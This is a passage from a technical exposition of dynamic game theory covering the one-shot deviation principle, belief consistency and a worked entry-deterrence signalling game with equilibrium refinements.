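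4. The new strategy last differs from π_i in period t − 1 or earlier. Repeat the replacement. After at most T rounds σ has turned into π_i, and its value has never fallen on the way.

So π_i was at least as good as σ from the start, at every history and for every type.

*Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, instead begins by computing the best attainable values V* by folding back, which means working back from the last stage and taking the maximum at each history. No continuation strategy can achieve more than V*, and a strategy passes all the one-shot tests exactly when its values equal V* everywhere. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, presents both steps for a single player with a fixed conjecture about everyone else's behaviour. The principle therefore concerns one player's planning, and an analyst applies it to each player in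 turn.

Optimality at the start of the game is a weaker requirement than the one-shot test. In an example from *Sequential Games*, Ann is certain that Bob will not burn money before they play. If he did, she would expect a payoff of 4 from one of her actions and 0 from the other. A plan that has her take the worse action in that case is still optimal at the start, because she gives the case probability zero, but it fails the one-shot test at the history where Bob has burned the money.

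### Infinite games

An infinite game may have no last deviation to undo. Discounting solves this, because payoffs far enough in the future hardly count. Suppose all one-shot tests hold, but some strategy σ gains ε > 0 over π_i at some history. Let σ_L follow σ for L periods from that history and π_i afterwards. The payoffs from σ and σ_L can differ only after those L periods. If payoffs within one period never differ by more than D, the total difference is at most

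D · δ^L / (1 − δ).

For large enough L this is less than ε, so σ_L still beats π_i. But σ_L departs from π_i in only finitely many periods, and the finite argument showed that no such strategy can gain, so σ cannot exist. For instance, with D = 1 and δ = 0.9, if an endless deviation gains 0.1, then following it for only the first 44 periods and then returning to π_i must also yield some gain.

*Sequential Games* uses this truncation argument for all games that are "continuous at infinity", meaning that two courses of play give nearly the same payoff if they agree for long enough. Discounted games with bounded payoffs satisfy this condition. Without it, a strategy can pass every one-shot test and still be suboptimal. For example, suppose a player may quit in any period and gets 0 for quitting at any time and 1 for never quitting, with no discounting. Quitting at every opportunity passes every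 test because continuing once and then quitting also gives 0, but the player would get 1 by never quitting.

### Counting the inequalities

A five-period game with two players and two actions each has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 public histories at which players act. If each player has two possible fixed types, each has 2 × 341 = 682 decision points and 2^682 pure strategies, a number with 206 digits. The one-shot tests need two inequalities per decision point, or 1,364 for each player.

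| Periods | Public histories | Decision points per player | Pure strategies per player | Inequalities per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) | 84 |
| 5 | 341 | 682 | 2^682 | 1,364 |
| 10 | 349,525 | 699,050 | 2^699,050 | 1,398,100 |

Counting strategies somewhat overstates the saving, because many strategies differ only at histories that the player's own earlier actions rule out, and each type can choose its plan separately. After merging the duplicates, one type in the five-period game still has 2^31 plans, about two billion, and these cover only comparisons made at the start of the game. The inequalities are also easy to evaluate. Each Q_i is a sum over the rival's two types and two actions, so all 2,728 inequalities for both players involve about 11,000 terms. If the proposed strategies are pure, half of the inequalities compare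 the planned action with itself and hold automatically.

The principle removes the need to compare whole strategies, but it does not shorten the history, so the list still grows fourfold with each extra period and is infinite in an infinite game.

### What beliefs must satisfy

Step 3 of the proof treated the value at an early history as an average of later values. This is correct only if the beliefs behind the later values are Bayesian updates of the earlier belief. Otherwise a player may use different probabilities to evaluate the same future action at different times, so a change of action that looks like an improvement later may be a loss under the earlier belief.

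Suppose that a hidden state, such as the type of a rival who never moves, is L or R with equal probability, and the player never observes it. Stopping pays 1 and ends the game. A player who continues chooses between a, which pays 3 in L and 0 in R, and b, which pays 0 in L and 1 in R. There is no discounting. Consider the strategy "stop, but choose b after continuing", together with a belief after continuing that the state is certainly R.

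| Comparison | Planned action | Alternative | One-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After continuing, if R is certain | b pays 1 | a pays 0 | Passes |
| At the start, if L and R are equally likely | Stopping pays 1 | Continuing and then choosing b pays 0.5 | Passes |

But continuing and then choosing a earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so the strategy isn't optimal. An analyst who instead valued continuing at V = 1, the value computed with the later belief, would find a tie at the start and also miss the gain.

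The error is in the belief. The player has seen only its own decision to continue, which tells it nothing about the others. If the belief stays at one half, a is worth 1.5 after continuing and b only 0.5, so the strategy fails. But continuing has probability zero under the strategies, so the faulty belief is permitted by weak sequential equilibrium, which applies Bayes' rule only at histories with positive probability. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2010) criticises this definition for admitting strategies that are not even subgame perfect.

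Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, showed that pre-consistency is enough for the one-shot principle to hold. Their working paper, *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1992), presents the result as a form of decentralisation, in which the analyst can check optimality separately at each point. In *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002), Perea weakened the condition to updating consistency and proved that it is both sufficient and necessary. It is necessary in the sense that, if beliefs violate it, the one-shot tests will accept a strategy that isn't optimal for some payoffs, though they may still give the right answer for the payoffs at hand. If stopping paid 2 in the example above, the tests would miss no profitable deviation at the start despite the faulty belief, since the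 best alternative would still be worth only 1.5.

Watson works with a slightly stronger condition, minimal consistency. Between two successive decision points, a player keeps its plan for the future and updates its belief about the others by conditional probability whenever the new information had positive probability under the old belief. The player's own past actions don't count as evidence. If the others have done something that the player gave probability zero, the new belief is unrestricted, but the player must update it in the same way from then on.

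For fixed types, the one-shot principle needs no separate consistency check if the analyst applies the earlier update formula from every history, including those that i reaches by deviating and those that follow a surprise.

Minimal consistency makes the tests valid, but it allows strange beliefs about other players. In one of Watson's examples, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and neither player sees it. Player 1 chooses an experiment that reports on the state. Player 2 observes the choice and the report, then decides whether to act. Acting gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and not acting gives 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to act.

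Player 1's best experiment always returns 1 in state 1 and returns 1 half the time in state 0. After a result of 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which makes player 2 just willing to act. Player 2 therefore acts with overall probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under an experiment that reveals the state perfectly. Yet minimal consistency allows an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses the perfect experiment. In that equilibrium, if player 1 switches to the first experiment and it returns 1, player 2 becomes certain that the state is 0 and refuses to act, so player 1 doesn't gain by switching.

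Given player 2's beliefs, both players are behaving optimally, so the tests here have not missed a deviation of several steps. But player 2 draws a conclusion about the state from a choice player 1 made without seeing it. Watson's stronger condition, plain consistency, rules this out. If a player considers two parts of the game independent and then receives information that amounts to one fact about each, plain consistency requires the player to update its belief about each part separately, even if one of the facts was a surprise. Player 2 then learns nothing about the state from player 1's unexpected choice. The probability after a report of 1 stays at 2/3, and player 1 chooses the better experiment in every equilibrium.

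Watson proves that even a moderate version of plain consistency implies minimal consistency, so the one-shot tests remain valid. The moderate version also guarantees subgame perfection in finite games. An analyst can therefore choose off-path beliefs in two stages, first requiring minimal consistency so that the inequalities are valid, then adding whatever restrictions seem reasonable for the application.

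### A linear programme for a best response

So far V_i has been the value of a particular strategy. The same inequalities can also find a best response if V_i becomes a list of unknowns. Fix the others' strategies and player i's beliefs. This doesn't require knowing i's best response, because a player's own strategy cancels out of its beliefs. Then

Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = (a known expected payoff) + δ · (a sum of unknown V_i((h,a),θ_i), each multiplied by a known probability).

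So each condition V_i ≥ Q_i is linear in the unknowns, and many lists of numbers satisfy all the conditions. In the partnership example, the conditions are V ≥ 12 for leaving and V ≥ 1 + 0.9V for staying, which simplifies to V ≥ 10. Every number from 12 upwards satisfies both, and the smallest, 12, is the value of the best response.

The same is true in general. The best-response values V_i* satisfy the inequalities, since each is the maximum of the corresponding action values. Let V_i be any other solution. In the last period, V_i is at least as large as the payoff from every action, so V_i ≥ V_i*. In any earlier period, if V_i ≥ V_i* in the next period, then each action value calculated from V_i is at least as large as the one calculated from V_i*. Since V_i is at least as large as every action value calculated from it, V_i ≥ V_i* in this period too. By backward induction, V_i* is the smallest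 solution at every history and for every type at once.

The same result holds in an infinite game with bounded values, and we can show it by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the best-response recursion, starting from V_i. The first round cannot raise the values because V_i satisfies the inequalities. Later rounds cannot raise them either, because smaller continuation values never produce larger action values. By the contraction property, the sequence converges to V_i*, which is therefore at most V_i.

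A computer can therefore find the best-response values with a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities:

minimise Σ_{h,θ_i} V_i(h,θ_i) subject to V_i(h,θ_i) ≥ Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) for all h, θ_i and a_i.

For one player in the five-period game, the linear programme has 682 unknowns and 1,364 constraints. Giving the terms of the sum different positive weights doesn't change the solution, because one of the lists that satisfy the constraints has the smallest value at every entry. At the solution, the best actions at each history are those whose constraints hold with equality. For a finite game with known opponents, working backward gives the same answer with less effort, but the linear form is useful because an analyst can add further constraints or combine the programmes of several players.

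The programme can give wrong values if the beliefs are wrong. In the example with states L and R, let V₁ be the value at the start and V₂ the value after continuing. With the incorrect belief that R is certain, the constraints are V₂ ≥ 0, V₂ ≥ 1, V₁ ≥ 1 and V₁ ≥ V₂, and the solution has V₁ = 1. With the correct belief, V₂ ≥ 1.5 replaces V₂ ≥ 1 as the binding constraint, and V₁ rises to 1.5.

*Sequential Games* notes that when several actions are equally good, a player can choose among them separately at each history and always obtain a best response. These choices may not preserve an equilibrium, because when a player switches between equally good actions, the other players may have to draw different conclusions from what they see, and their own best responses may change.

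### Local sequential rationality

To find an equilibrium, the analyst must treat everybody's strategies and beliefs as unknown too. Q_i then contains products of unknown beliefs, action probabilities and values, so the inequalities are no longer linear, but each still concerns a single decision point. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium with Local Sequential Rationality and Its Computation*, call this condition local sequential rationality. The global version compares the planned strategy with every other strategy from each decision point on. A player's payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen at a single decision point, but when the player changes several decisions together, it involves products of the player's own action probabilities. The optimisation problem is then non-convex and may have local optima that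 are not the best available.

Cao and Dang start from an assessment that already meets the limit condition of sequential equilibrium, known as consistency. They prove by backward induction that such an assessment is a sequential equilibrium exactly when no player gives positive probability to an action that is worse than another at the same decision point. They then write this as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. For private types, let λ_i(h,θ_i,a_i) be the amount by which an action falls short of the best one, and let P be the probability of a history and types under the strategies. The system is

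- Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) + λ_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = V_i(h,θ_i),
- π_i(a_i|h,θ_i) · λ_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = 0, with π_i ≥ 0 and λ_i ≥ 0,
- Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i|h,θ_i) = 1,
- P(h,θ_i) · μ_i(θ_-i|h,θ_i) = P(h,θ_i,θ_-i).

The first two lines restate the inequalities from the start of this section, with λ_i as the difference between their two sides. The last line is Bayes' rule without the division. At an off-path history both of its sides are zero, so every belief satisfies it, including the faulty one in the example with L and R, and so the theorem has to assume consistency separately. Cao and Dang obtain consistent assessments by requiring every action to have a small positive probability and then letting that probability shrink to zero, which also gives them a way to compute equilibria.

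Nash equilibrium needs a different treatment because it doesn't require optimal behaviour at histories with probability zero. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, point out that if each decision point is treated as a separate player, a Nash equilibrium among those players may not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The example with L and R shows why. If one person decides whether to stop and another would choose between a and b, neither can gain by deviating alone from "stop, then b". The second never moves, and the first does better by stopping than by continuing to b. A single player who controls both decisions would switch to continuing and choosing a.

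Cao and Dang's solution uses two strategies for each player, the one under test and a second that gives the player's best action at each later decision point, including points that the tested strategy rules out. The second strategy is based on beliefs that depend only on chance and the other players' actions. The tested strategy then has to be locally optimal only at decision points that play can reach, assuming the player follows the second strategy afterwards.

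In the example, the belief after continuing is one half, so the second strategy chooses a there. Continuing is then worth 1.5, more than the 1 from stopping, so "stop, then b" fails. If stopping paid 2 instead, "stop, then b" would pass and be a Nash equilibrium, although b would still be the wrong choice after continuing. Requiring the two strategies to coincide excludes this equilibrium. Cao and Dang call the stricter concept semi-sequential equilibrium.

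## A two-period game worked through

An incumbent firm is either tough (T), with probability 0.4, or weak (W). In period 1 it fights a challenger (F) or accommodates it (A). In period 2 a new entrant, who has seen what the incumbent did, enters the market or stays out. The incumbent knows its own type. The entrant doesn't, but it observes a signal, h or l, that the incumbent never sees. The signal is h with probability 0.75 if the incumbent is tough and 0.25 if it is weak. This signal is the entrant's private type, so the two players' types are correlated. The public history in period 2 is F or A, and h always denotes the signal.

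| Period | Event | Tough incumbent | Weak incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incumbent fights | 0 | −1 | – |
| 1 | Incumbent accommodates | −1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | Entrant stays out | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Entrant enters | 0 | 0 | −1 against T, +1 against W |

There is no discounting, so δ = 1.

Without the signal, this game is the end of a well-known model of reputation. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), one monopolist faces a series of possible entrants. If everybody knows that the monopolist loses by fighting, it won't fight the last entrant, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the start. Kreps and Wilson showed that a small chance that the monopolist likes fighting reverses this, because a monopolist that loses by fighting then fights early entrants to look like one that enjoys it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a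 similar conclusion in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*.

### The entrant's beliefs

The four combinations of incumbent and signal have these probabilities:

| | Signal h | Signal l | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

Before the incumbent moves, an entrant with signal h believes that the incumbent is tough with probability 0.30/0.45 = 2/3, and an entrant with signal l believes this with probability 0.10/0.55 = 2/11. The prior odds of a tough incumbent are 2 to 3; signal h multiplies these odds by 3 and signal l divides them by 3. The incumbent's beliefs about the entrant's signal also depend on the incumbent's own type, since type T expects signal h with probability 3/4 and type W expects it with probability 1/4.

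If the entrant thinks the incumbent is tough with probability q, entering is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. It enters if q is below ½, stays out if q is above ½, and is indifferent at ½.

### Finding the equilibrium

Suppose that T always fights, and let x be the probability that W fights. Neither extreme value of x works:

- If x = 0, fighting proves that the incumbent is tough, so the entrant stays out after F. W could then earn −1 + 3 = 2 by fighting, against 0 from accommodating.
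- If x = 1, fighting reveals nothing. Signal h keeps the entrant out and signal l lets it in. W expects h with probability 1/4, so fighting is worth −1 + 3 × ¼ = −¼, while accommodating is worth at least 0.

So W must randomise, which requires fighting and accommodating to be equally good. Only W accommodates, so after A the entrant knows the incumbent is weak and enters. Accommodating is therefore worth 0. Fighting is also worth 0 only if W expects the entrant to stay out after F with probability 1/3.

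An entrant with signal h can supply at most 1/4 of that, so one with signal l must sometimes stay out too. It can't always stay out, because the h entrant, who is more convinced that the incumbent is tough, would then do the same, and the probability would be 1. The l entrant therefore randomises, so its belief after F must be exactly ½:

(2/11) / (2/11 + (9/11)·x) = ½, which gives x = 2/9.

With this x, the h entrant's belief after F is (2/3) / (2/3 + (1/3)·(2/9)) = 9/10, and it stays out. Let y be the probability that the l entrant stays out. W's indifference requires

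¼ + ¾·y = 1/3, which gives y = 1/9.

Each randomising player's probabilities are those that make the other player indifferent. If keeping the entrant out were worth 3.6 to the incumbent instead of 3, W would therefore still fight with probability 2/9. Only the l entrant's strategy would change, with its probability of staying out falling from 1/9 to 1/27.

### Values and inequalities

| | Tough | Weak |
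|---|---|---|
| Probability that the entrant stays out after F | ¾ + ¼ × 1/9 = 7/9 | ¼ + ¾ × 1/9 = 1/3 |
| Continuation value after F | 7/3 | 1 |
| Q(F) | 0 + 7/3 = 7/3 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Q(A) | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| V | 7/3 | 0 |

The ex ante value is J = 0.4 × 7/3 + 0.6 × 0 = 14/15.

The two types have different continuation values even though their period-2 payoffs are the same, 3 if the entrant stays out and 0 if it enters. The values differ only because T considers signal h more likely than W does. *Informative tests in signaling environments* (Weksler and Zik, 2022) studies this effect in a model where the sender's payoff never depends directly on its type. In that model, the receiver privately sees a test result, so high and low types expect different treatment after the same action.

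In *Too cool for school* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002), the effect is strong enough to make the best types stop signalling. A job applicant decides whether to mention good school grades to an interviewer, who will also read a reference that the applicant hasn't seen. Suppose that only medium applicants mention their grades, so anyone who mentions them is valued at 700. A medium applicant who keeps quiet might get a good or a bad reference, and expects to be valued at 650. A high applicant can count on a good reference, and is valued at 900 after keeping quiet. In an experiment, subjects played a game with such extra information and one without it. Play began almost identically in both, but high types then often stopped signalling in the game with extra information and almost never did in the other.

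An outsider who sees F believes that the incumbent is tough with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/9) = ¾, so the ex ante value after F is ¾ × 7/3 + ¼ × 1 = 2. As in the earlier investment example, this average can't replace a type's own value. Using it for W would give fighting a value of 1 instead of 0.

There are six decision points with two actions each, so the equilibrium has to satisfy twelve inequalities of the form V ≥ Q:

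| Who decides | Belief that the incumbent is tough | Planned behaviour | Action values | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | – | Fight | Fight 7/3, accommodate −1 | 7/3 |
| W | – | Fight with probability 2/9 | Fight 0, accommodate 0 | 0 |
| Entrant with h, after F | 9/10 | Stay out | Stay out 0, enter −4/5 | 0 |
| Entrant with l, after F | 1/2 | Stay out with probability 1/9 | Stay out 0, enter 0 | 0 |
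| Entrant with h, after A | 0 | Enter | Stay out 0, enter 1 | 1 |
| Entrant with l, after A | 0 | Enter | Stay out 0, enter 1 | 1 |

All twelve constraints hold. Each player moves only once in this game, so every deviation is a one-shot deviation. Checking the equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's longer game requires the one-shot deviation principle, which they call by Bellman's name.

The same table gives the entrant's interim values at the start of the game. The entrant earns 1 after A and 0 after F, so its value is the probability of A given its signal. This is 1/3 × 7/9 = 7/27 with signal h and 9/11 × 7/9 = 7/11 with signal l. As a check, the average of these values, 0.45 × 7/27 + 0.55 × 7/11 = 7/15, equals the overall probability of A, 0.6 × 7/9.

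### The cost of using one belief for both signals

Suppose an analyst ignores the signal and gives every entrant the outsider's belief of 0.4. The condition for an indifferent entrant after F becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x) = ½,

so x = 2/3. W is indifferent if the entrant stays out after F with probability 1/3. This is what Kreps and Wilson's solution gives when the entrant has no signal. With these payoffs, their formula for the weak incumbent's probability of fighting reduces to p/(1 − p), where p is the entrant's prior belief that the incumbent is tough. The formula gives 2/3 for p = 0.4 and the correct 2/9 for p = 2/11. The analyst has used a sound formula with a belief that no entrant in this game holds.

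Every inequality passes under the single belief. Under the entrant's real beliefs, both comparisons after F fail:

| Signal | Belief in T after F | Value of entering | Value of the plan (enter with probability 2/3) | Best value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| l | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The h entrant enters too often and the l entrant not often enough. Under the analyst's strategies, both signals are equally likely after F, so the average value of entering is ½ × (−½) + ½ × ½ = 0. The indifference the analyst found therefore holds only on average across the two entrants.

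If the entrant's behaviour is corrected so that h stays out and l enters, fighting is worth −¼ to W, who would then stop fighting. The analyst also predicts fighting in 80% of games, when the correct figure is 8/15, or about 53%, and puts the tough incumbent's value at 1 instead of 7/3.

### A second equilibrium

In the equilibrium above, both F and A have positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. Now suppose that both types of incumbent accommodate. Then the entrant learns nothing from observing A, the h entrant stays out and the l entrant enters. T earns −1 + 3 × ¾ = 5/4 and W earns 3 × ¼ = ¾.

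Fighting is now off-path, so Bayes' rule does not determine the entrant's belief after it. We assume the entrant takes F as proof that the incumbent is weak. It then enters after F whatever its signal, so T would get 0 from fighting and W would get −1. Neither type gains by deviating. The entrant's behaviour is also optimal. After A, entering is worth −1/3 with signal h and 7/11 with signal l. After F, entering is worth 1 because the entrant is sure the incumbent is weak. All twelve inequalities hold again.

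If the entrant instead keeps its initial beliefs after F, the h entrant stays out. T then gets 3 × ¾ = 9/4 by fighting, a gain of 1, so the equilibrium no longer holds. The two cases have the same payoffs and the same strategies on the path, and differ only in the entrant's belief after F, which is off the path.

The next table varies this belief. Its first column gives the outsider's probability that a fighting incumbent is tough, which the entrant updates after seeing one of two signals. The incumbent can't see the signal, so its decision to fight can't depend on it. The outsider's belief is therefore enough to determine the entrant's belief after each signal.

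| Outsider's belief after F | Belief with h | Belief with l | Entrant's response | T's payoff from F (5/4 from A) | W's payoff from F (3/4 from A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Enters with either signal | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 3/7 | 1/13 | Enters with either signal | 0 | −1 |
| 0.4 (the prior) | 2/3 | 2/11 | h stays out, l enters | 9/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays out with either signal | 3 | 2 |

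After F, the h entrant is indifferent if the outsider believes the incumbent is tough with probability ¼. The equilibrium exists if this probability is lower, or if it is exactly ¼ and the h entrant enters often enough. It does not exist if the probability is higher. The analyst must therefore assume that a weak incumbent is at least twice as likely as a tough one to fight by surprise, but doesn't have to be certain that a fighter is weak.

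No other outcome is possible. If T always fights, the earlier argument leads to W fighting with probability 2/9. If T sometimes fights and W never does, F proves toughness, so T prefers to fight every time. If W always fights and T sometimes accommodates, A proves toughness, so W switches to A. If only W ever fights, F proves weakness, so W stops fighting. If both randomise, T needs the entrant to stay out less often after F than after A, while W needs it to stay out more often. Since T puts more weight on signal h, F would have to make the h entrant more willing to enter and the l entrant less willing. This is impossible because F moves both entrants' beliefs in the same direction.

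| Value at the start | T fights, W fights with probability 2/9 | Both accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Tough incumbent | 7/3 | 5/4 |
| Weak incumbent | 0 | 3/4 |
| Incumbent, ex ante | 14/15 | 19/20 |
| Entrant with h | 7/27 | 0 |
| Entrant with l | 7/11 | 7/11 |

Before learning its type, the incumbent would slightly prefer the equilibrium in which it always accommodates. That equilibrium depends on the entrant's signal. If the entrant held the single belief 0.4, it would enter after A, so T would get −1 from accommodating and at least 0 from fighting, whatever the entrant believed after F. An analyst who ignores the signal therefore misses this equilibrium and gets the other one wrong.

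### Which off-path beliefs are reasonable?

Kreps and Wilson found the same kind of equilibrium in their model. In their example, entrants initially believe the monopolist is strong with probability 2/3, both types acquiesce, and a fight lowers that probability to 1/4. They called this "not very sensible", since a strong monopolist seems at least as likely as a weak one to fight unexpectedly. They therefore required beliefs to be "plausible", meaning that replacing an acquiescence in the history with a fight never lowers the probability that the monopolist is strong. In the present game, this requirement keeps the h entrant out after F and removes the equilibrium in which both types accommodate. Kreps and Wilson proved that in their game, plausible beliefs leave only one pattern of play on the equilibrium path, except at certain borderline values of the prior.

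The intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, is a more general test. After an unexpected action, it excludes from the other player's beliefs any type that could not gain from that action, whatever belief the other player responded to optimally. An equilibrium fails if some type would then be certain to gain by deviating. The equilibrium in which both types accommodate passes. If the entrant always stayed out after F, T would get 3 and W would get 2, both more than they get from A, so the criterion excludes neither type and the entrant may go on believing that a fighter is weak. Such equilibria often survive when the receiver has extra information because, according to Feltovich and colleagues, good types already do fairly well without separating themselves and so have less to gain from a costly signal.

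A stricter test does remove it. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduced divine equilibrium, which restricts off-path beliefs by comparing how readily different types would deviate. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a strong version called D1, which gives a type probability zero if some other type would strictly gain from the deviation under every response that makes the first type willing to deviate. Weksler and Zik apply D1 to the belief held before the receiver's private information arrives, which here is the outsider's belief. T gains from fighting if that belief is above ¼, whereas W needs it to be at least ¾. Under D1, the entrant therefore attributes F to T and stays out, so T deviates to earn 3. Divinity only requires the entrant to give W no more weight than the prior does, but that is enough because T already gains 1 at the prior.

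In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) discusses a weakness of all these tests that Joseph Stiglitz pointed out. The tests change the belief after the unexpected action but not after the expected one. In Zeng's example, workers have productivity 1 or 2, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much. If one worker in ten has low productivity and nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.9. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium because a small amount of education could attract only high types, who would then earn almost 2. But if the high types left, employers would pay uneducated workers only 1, so the low types would get the same education. The wage for educated workers would then fall to 1.9, and the high types would have paid for their education and gained nothing.

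If T started fighting in the entry game, entrants would take accommodation as a sign of weakness. W's value from A would then fall from ¾ to 0, so W would begin to fight too. These adjustments lead to the equilibrium with the 2/9 probability, where T still earns 7/3 instead of 5/4.

Zeng's alternative test compares whole equilibria in this way. The test is whether the other types would follow those that prefer one equilibrium. Zeng's receivers have no private signal, but the same reasoning favours the equilibrium in which T fights. Once T has left, W gets no more by staying with A than it would get in that equilibrium. Conversely, if W left to accommodate, F would prove toughness and T would earn 3 by continuing to fight.

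*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) derives off-path beliefs from experience. In the model, new senders try unusual actions to find out how receivers will respond, and some types try a given action more often than others. Receivers learn which types tend to take these actions. If tough incumbents, who lose nothing by fighting, experiment with F at least as often as weak ones, the outsider's belief after F that the incumbent is tough is at least 0.4. The equilibrium in which both types accommodate requires this belief to be ¼ or less, so it would not survive.

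## Replacing the history by beliefs

The number of inequalities still grows with every extra period, but much of this growth is unnecessary if different histories leave the players in the same position. Suppose two sequences of investments lead to the same beliefs about everybody's costs, and no firm's strategy treats the two sequences differently. The future is then the same after both, so one value is enough. V_i(h,θ_i) becomes V_i(b,θ_i), where b is the public belief. For two players with two possible types each, drawn independently, b consists of two probabilities, however long the game lasts.

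The condition on strategies is easy to overlook. If a rival retaliates after one of the sequences but not the other, the two sequences have different values even though the beliefs are the same. So whether a summary of the history is good enough depends on how the other players behave.

### What a summary must preserve

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, first define a good summary for one player while the other players' strategies are fixed. It must meet three conditions:

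- The player can compute the new summary from the old one and the latest observations.
- The expected payoff from each action this period depends on the player's information only through the summary.
- The probabilities of next period's summary, after each action, also depend on that information only through the current summary.

The Bellman recursion can then run on the summary alone. In the last period, the action values depend only on the summary, so V does too. In the period before, both parts of each action value (the current payoff and the expected V) depend only on the summary, so V again does too. The same argument applies to each earlier period.

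For one person facing a hidden state, the belief about that state always meets these conditions. In a game, payoffs and probabilities also depend on whatever information the other players respond to. Tang and colleagues therefore give a test for a set of summaries, one per player. If the others act only on their own summaries, each player's summary must be as good as the player's full information for predicting the current state and the others' summaries. Each player then needs to work out only what the others will act on, not everything they remember.

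When the other players' actions depend only on the belief b and their own types, player i has a best response that depends only on b and θ_i. So if the inequalities for V_i(b,θ_i) hold, player i cannot gain from a deviation that uses the full history.

### Beliefs that do not depend on strategies

The easiest games are those in which the public belief is strategy-independent, meaning that anyone can compute it from the public history and the rules of the game without knowing the players' strategies. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, list several such games, which have this property for different reasons:

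- Private information soon becomes public. If players share all observations and actions one period late, an action reveals nothing new, because the observation behind it becomes public at the same time. This fails with longer delays, since the others then see an action before they see the observation that prompted it.
- Private information has no bearing on the future. In one example, each player's local conditions next period depend on a state that everyone sees and on the public actions, but not on today's local conditions.
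- The players do not see one another's actions. If they only share observations of a process that they cannot influence, there are no actions to interpret.

Nayyar and colleagues replace each player with a virtual player who sees only the public information. The virtual player chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for each piece of private information the real player might have. The virtual players all know the same things, so they play a game with symmetric information, and its Nash equilibria correspond to those of the original game. The public belief is the state of this new game. Working backward, an analyst solves a one-period game for each possible belief, with next period's values added to the payoffs.

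In their example, a state is 0 or 1. Player 1 sees it, player 2 reads it correctly with probability 2/3, and they share everything one period later. Each period therefore adds one of 16 combinations of state, reading and two actions to the public history. But the probability that the next state is 0 can take only three values:

| Last period | Probability that the state is now 0 |
|---|---|
| State 0, matching actions | 1/4 |
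| State 1, matching actions | 1/2 |
| Different actions | 2/5 |

By the third period there are 256 public histories but still only three beliefs. Consider a two-period version in which each player minimizes its expected cost. In the last period, both choose action 1 in equilibrium, and player 1's expected cost is the probability that the state is 1, which is 3/4, 1/2 or 3/5 depending on the belief. Adding these expected costs to the first-period costs gives a one-period game. This game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses the opposite of what it observes, and the total expected cost is 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2.

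Strategy-independence also lets a virtual player choose the best action separately for each piece of private information. Without it, the next belief would depend on the whole prescription, so changing the action for one type would also change what the actions of the other types reveal.

### When actions signal

In the earlier investment example, the public belief is strategy-dependent, because what outsiders learn from an investment depends on the strategy they expect of firm 2. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish four cases according to whose payoffs the private information affects:

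| Whose payoffs the private information affects | Does signalling occur? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner's now and later, but not the others' later | Yes, because the others use it to predict the owner's actions | A bidder's own valuation in a series of auctions |
| The others' later, but not its owner's now | Possibly | Cheap talk, in which a costless message concerns something that matters to the listener |
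| Its owner's now and the others' later | Possibly | The incumbent's toughness in the entry game |
| Nobody's from the next period on | No | Set-up costs that firms draw anew each period |

In the two middle cases, the outcome depends on whether the owner gains by revealing information. The entry game has an equilibrium in which entrants learn from a fight and another in which both types accommodate, so entrants learn nothing.

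Even in the last case, players may use irrelevant private information to coordinate, for instance on when to punish another player, and this can create additional equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues don't count this as signalling, because the information serves only to coordinate. They place the games of Nayyar and colleagues in that case, but not all of those games fit. When players share observations of a lasting process but never see one another's actions, private information can matter to every player's future payoffs, but there is no signalling.

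### Independent types and public actions

Suppose that types start out independent and evolve independently given the actions, which everybody sees. The public belief is then a product of one marginal belief per player:

b(θ) = b_1(θ_1) · b_2(θ_2) · … · b_n(θ_n).

The belief about the players' types is a product of their marginals at the start by assumption. When the players act, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by each player's action probability π_j(a_j|h,θ_j), and when types change, the update uses each player's transition probability K_j. Each factor involves only one player's type, so the new belief is again a product, whatever the strategies. For five players with three types each, a joint belief requires 242 numbers, while the marginals require only 10.

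Let γ_j(a_j|θ_j) be the prescription that player j is expected to follow at belief b, and let F(b,γ,a) be the belief after actions a. The recursion becomes

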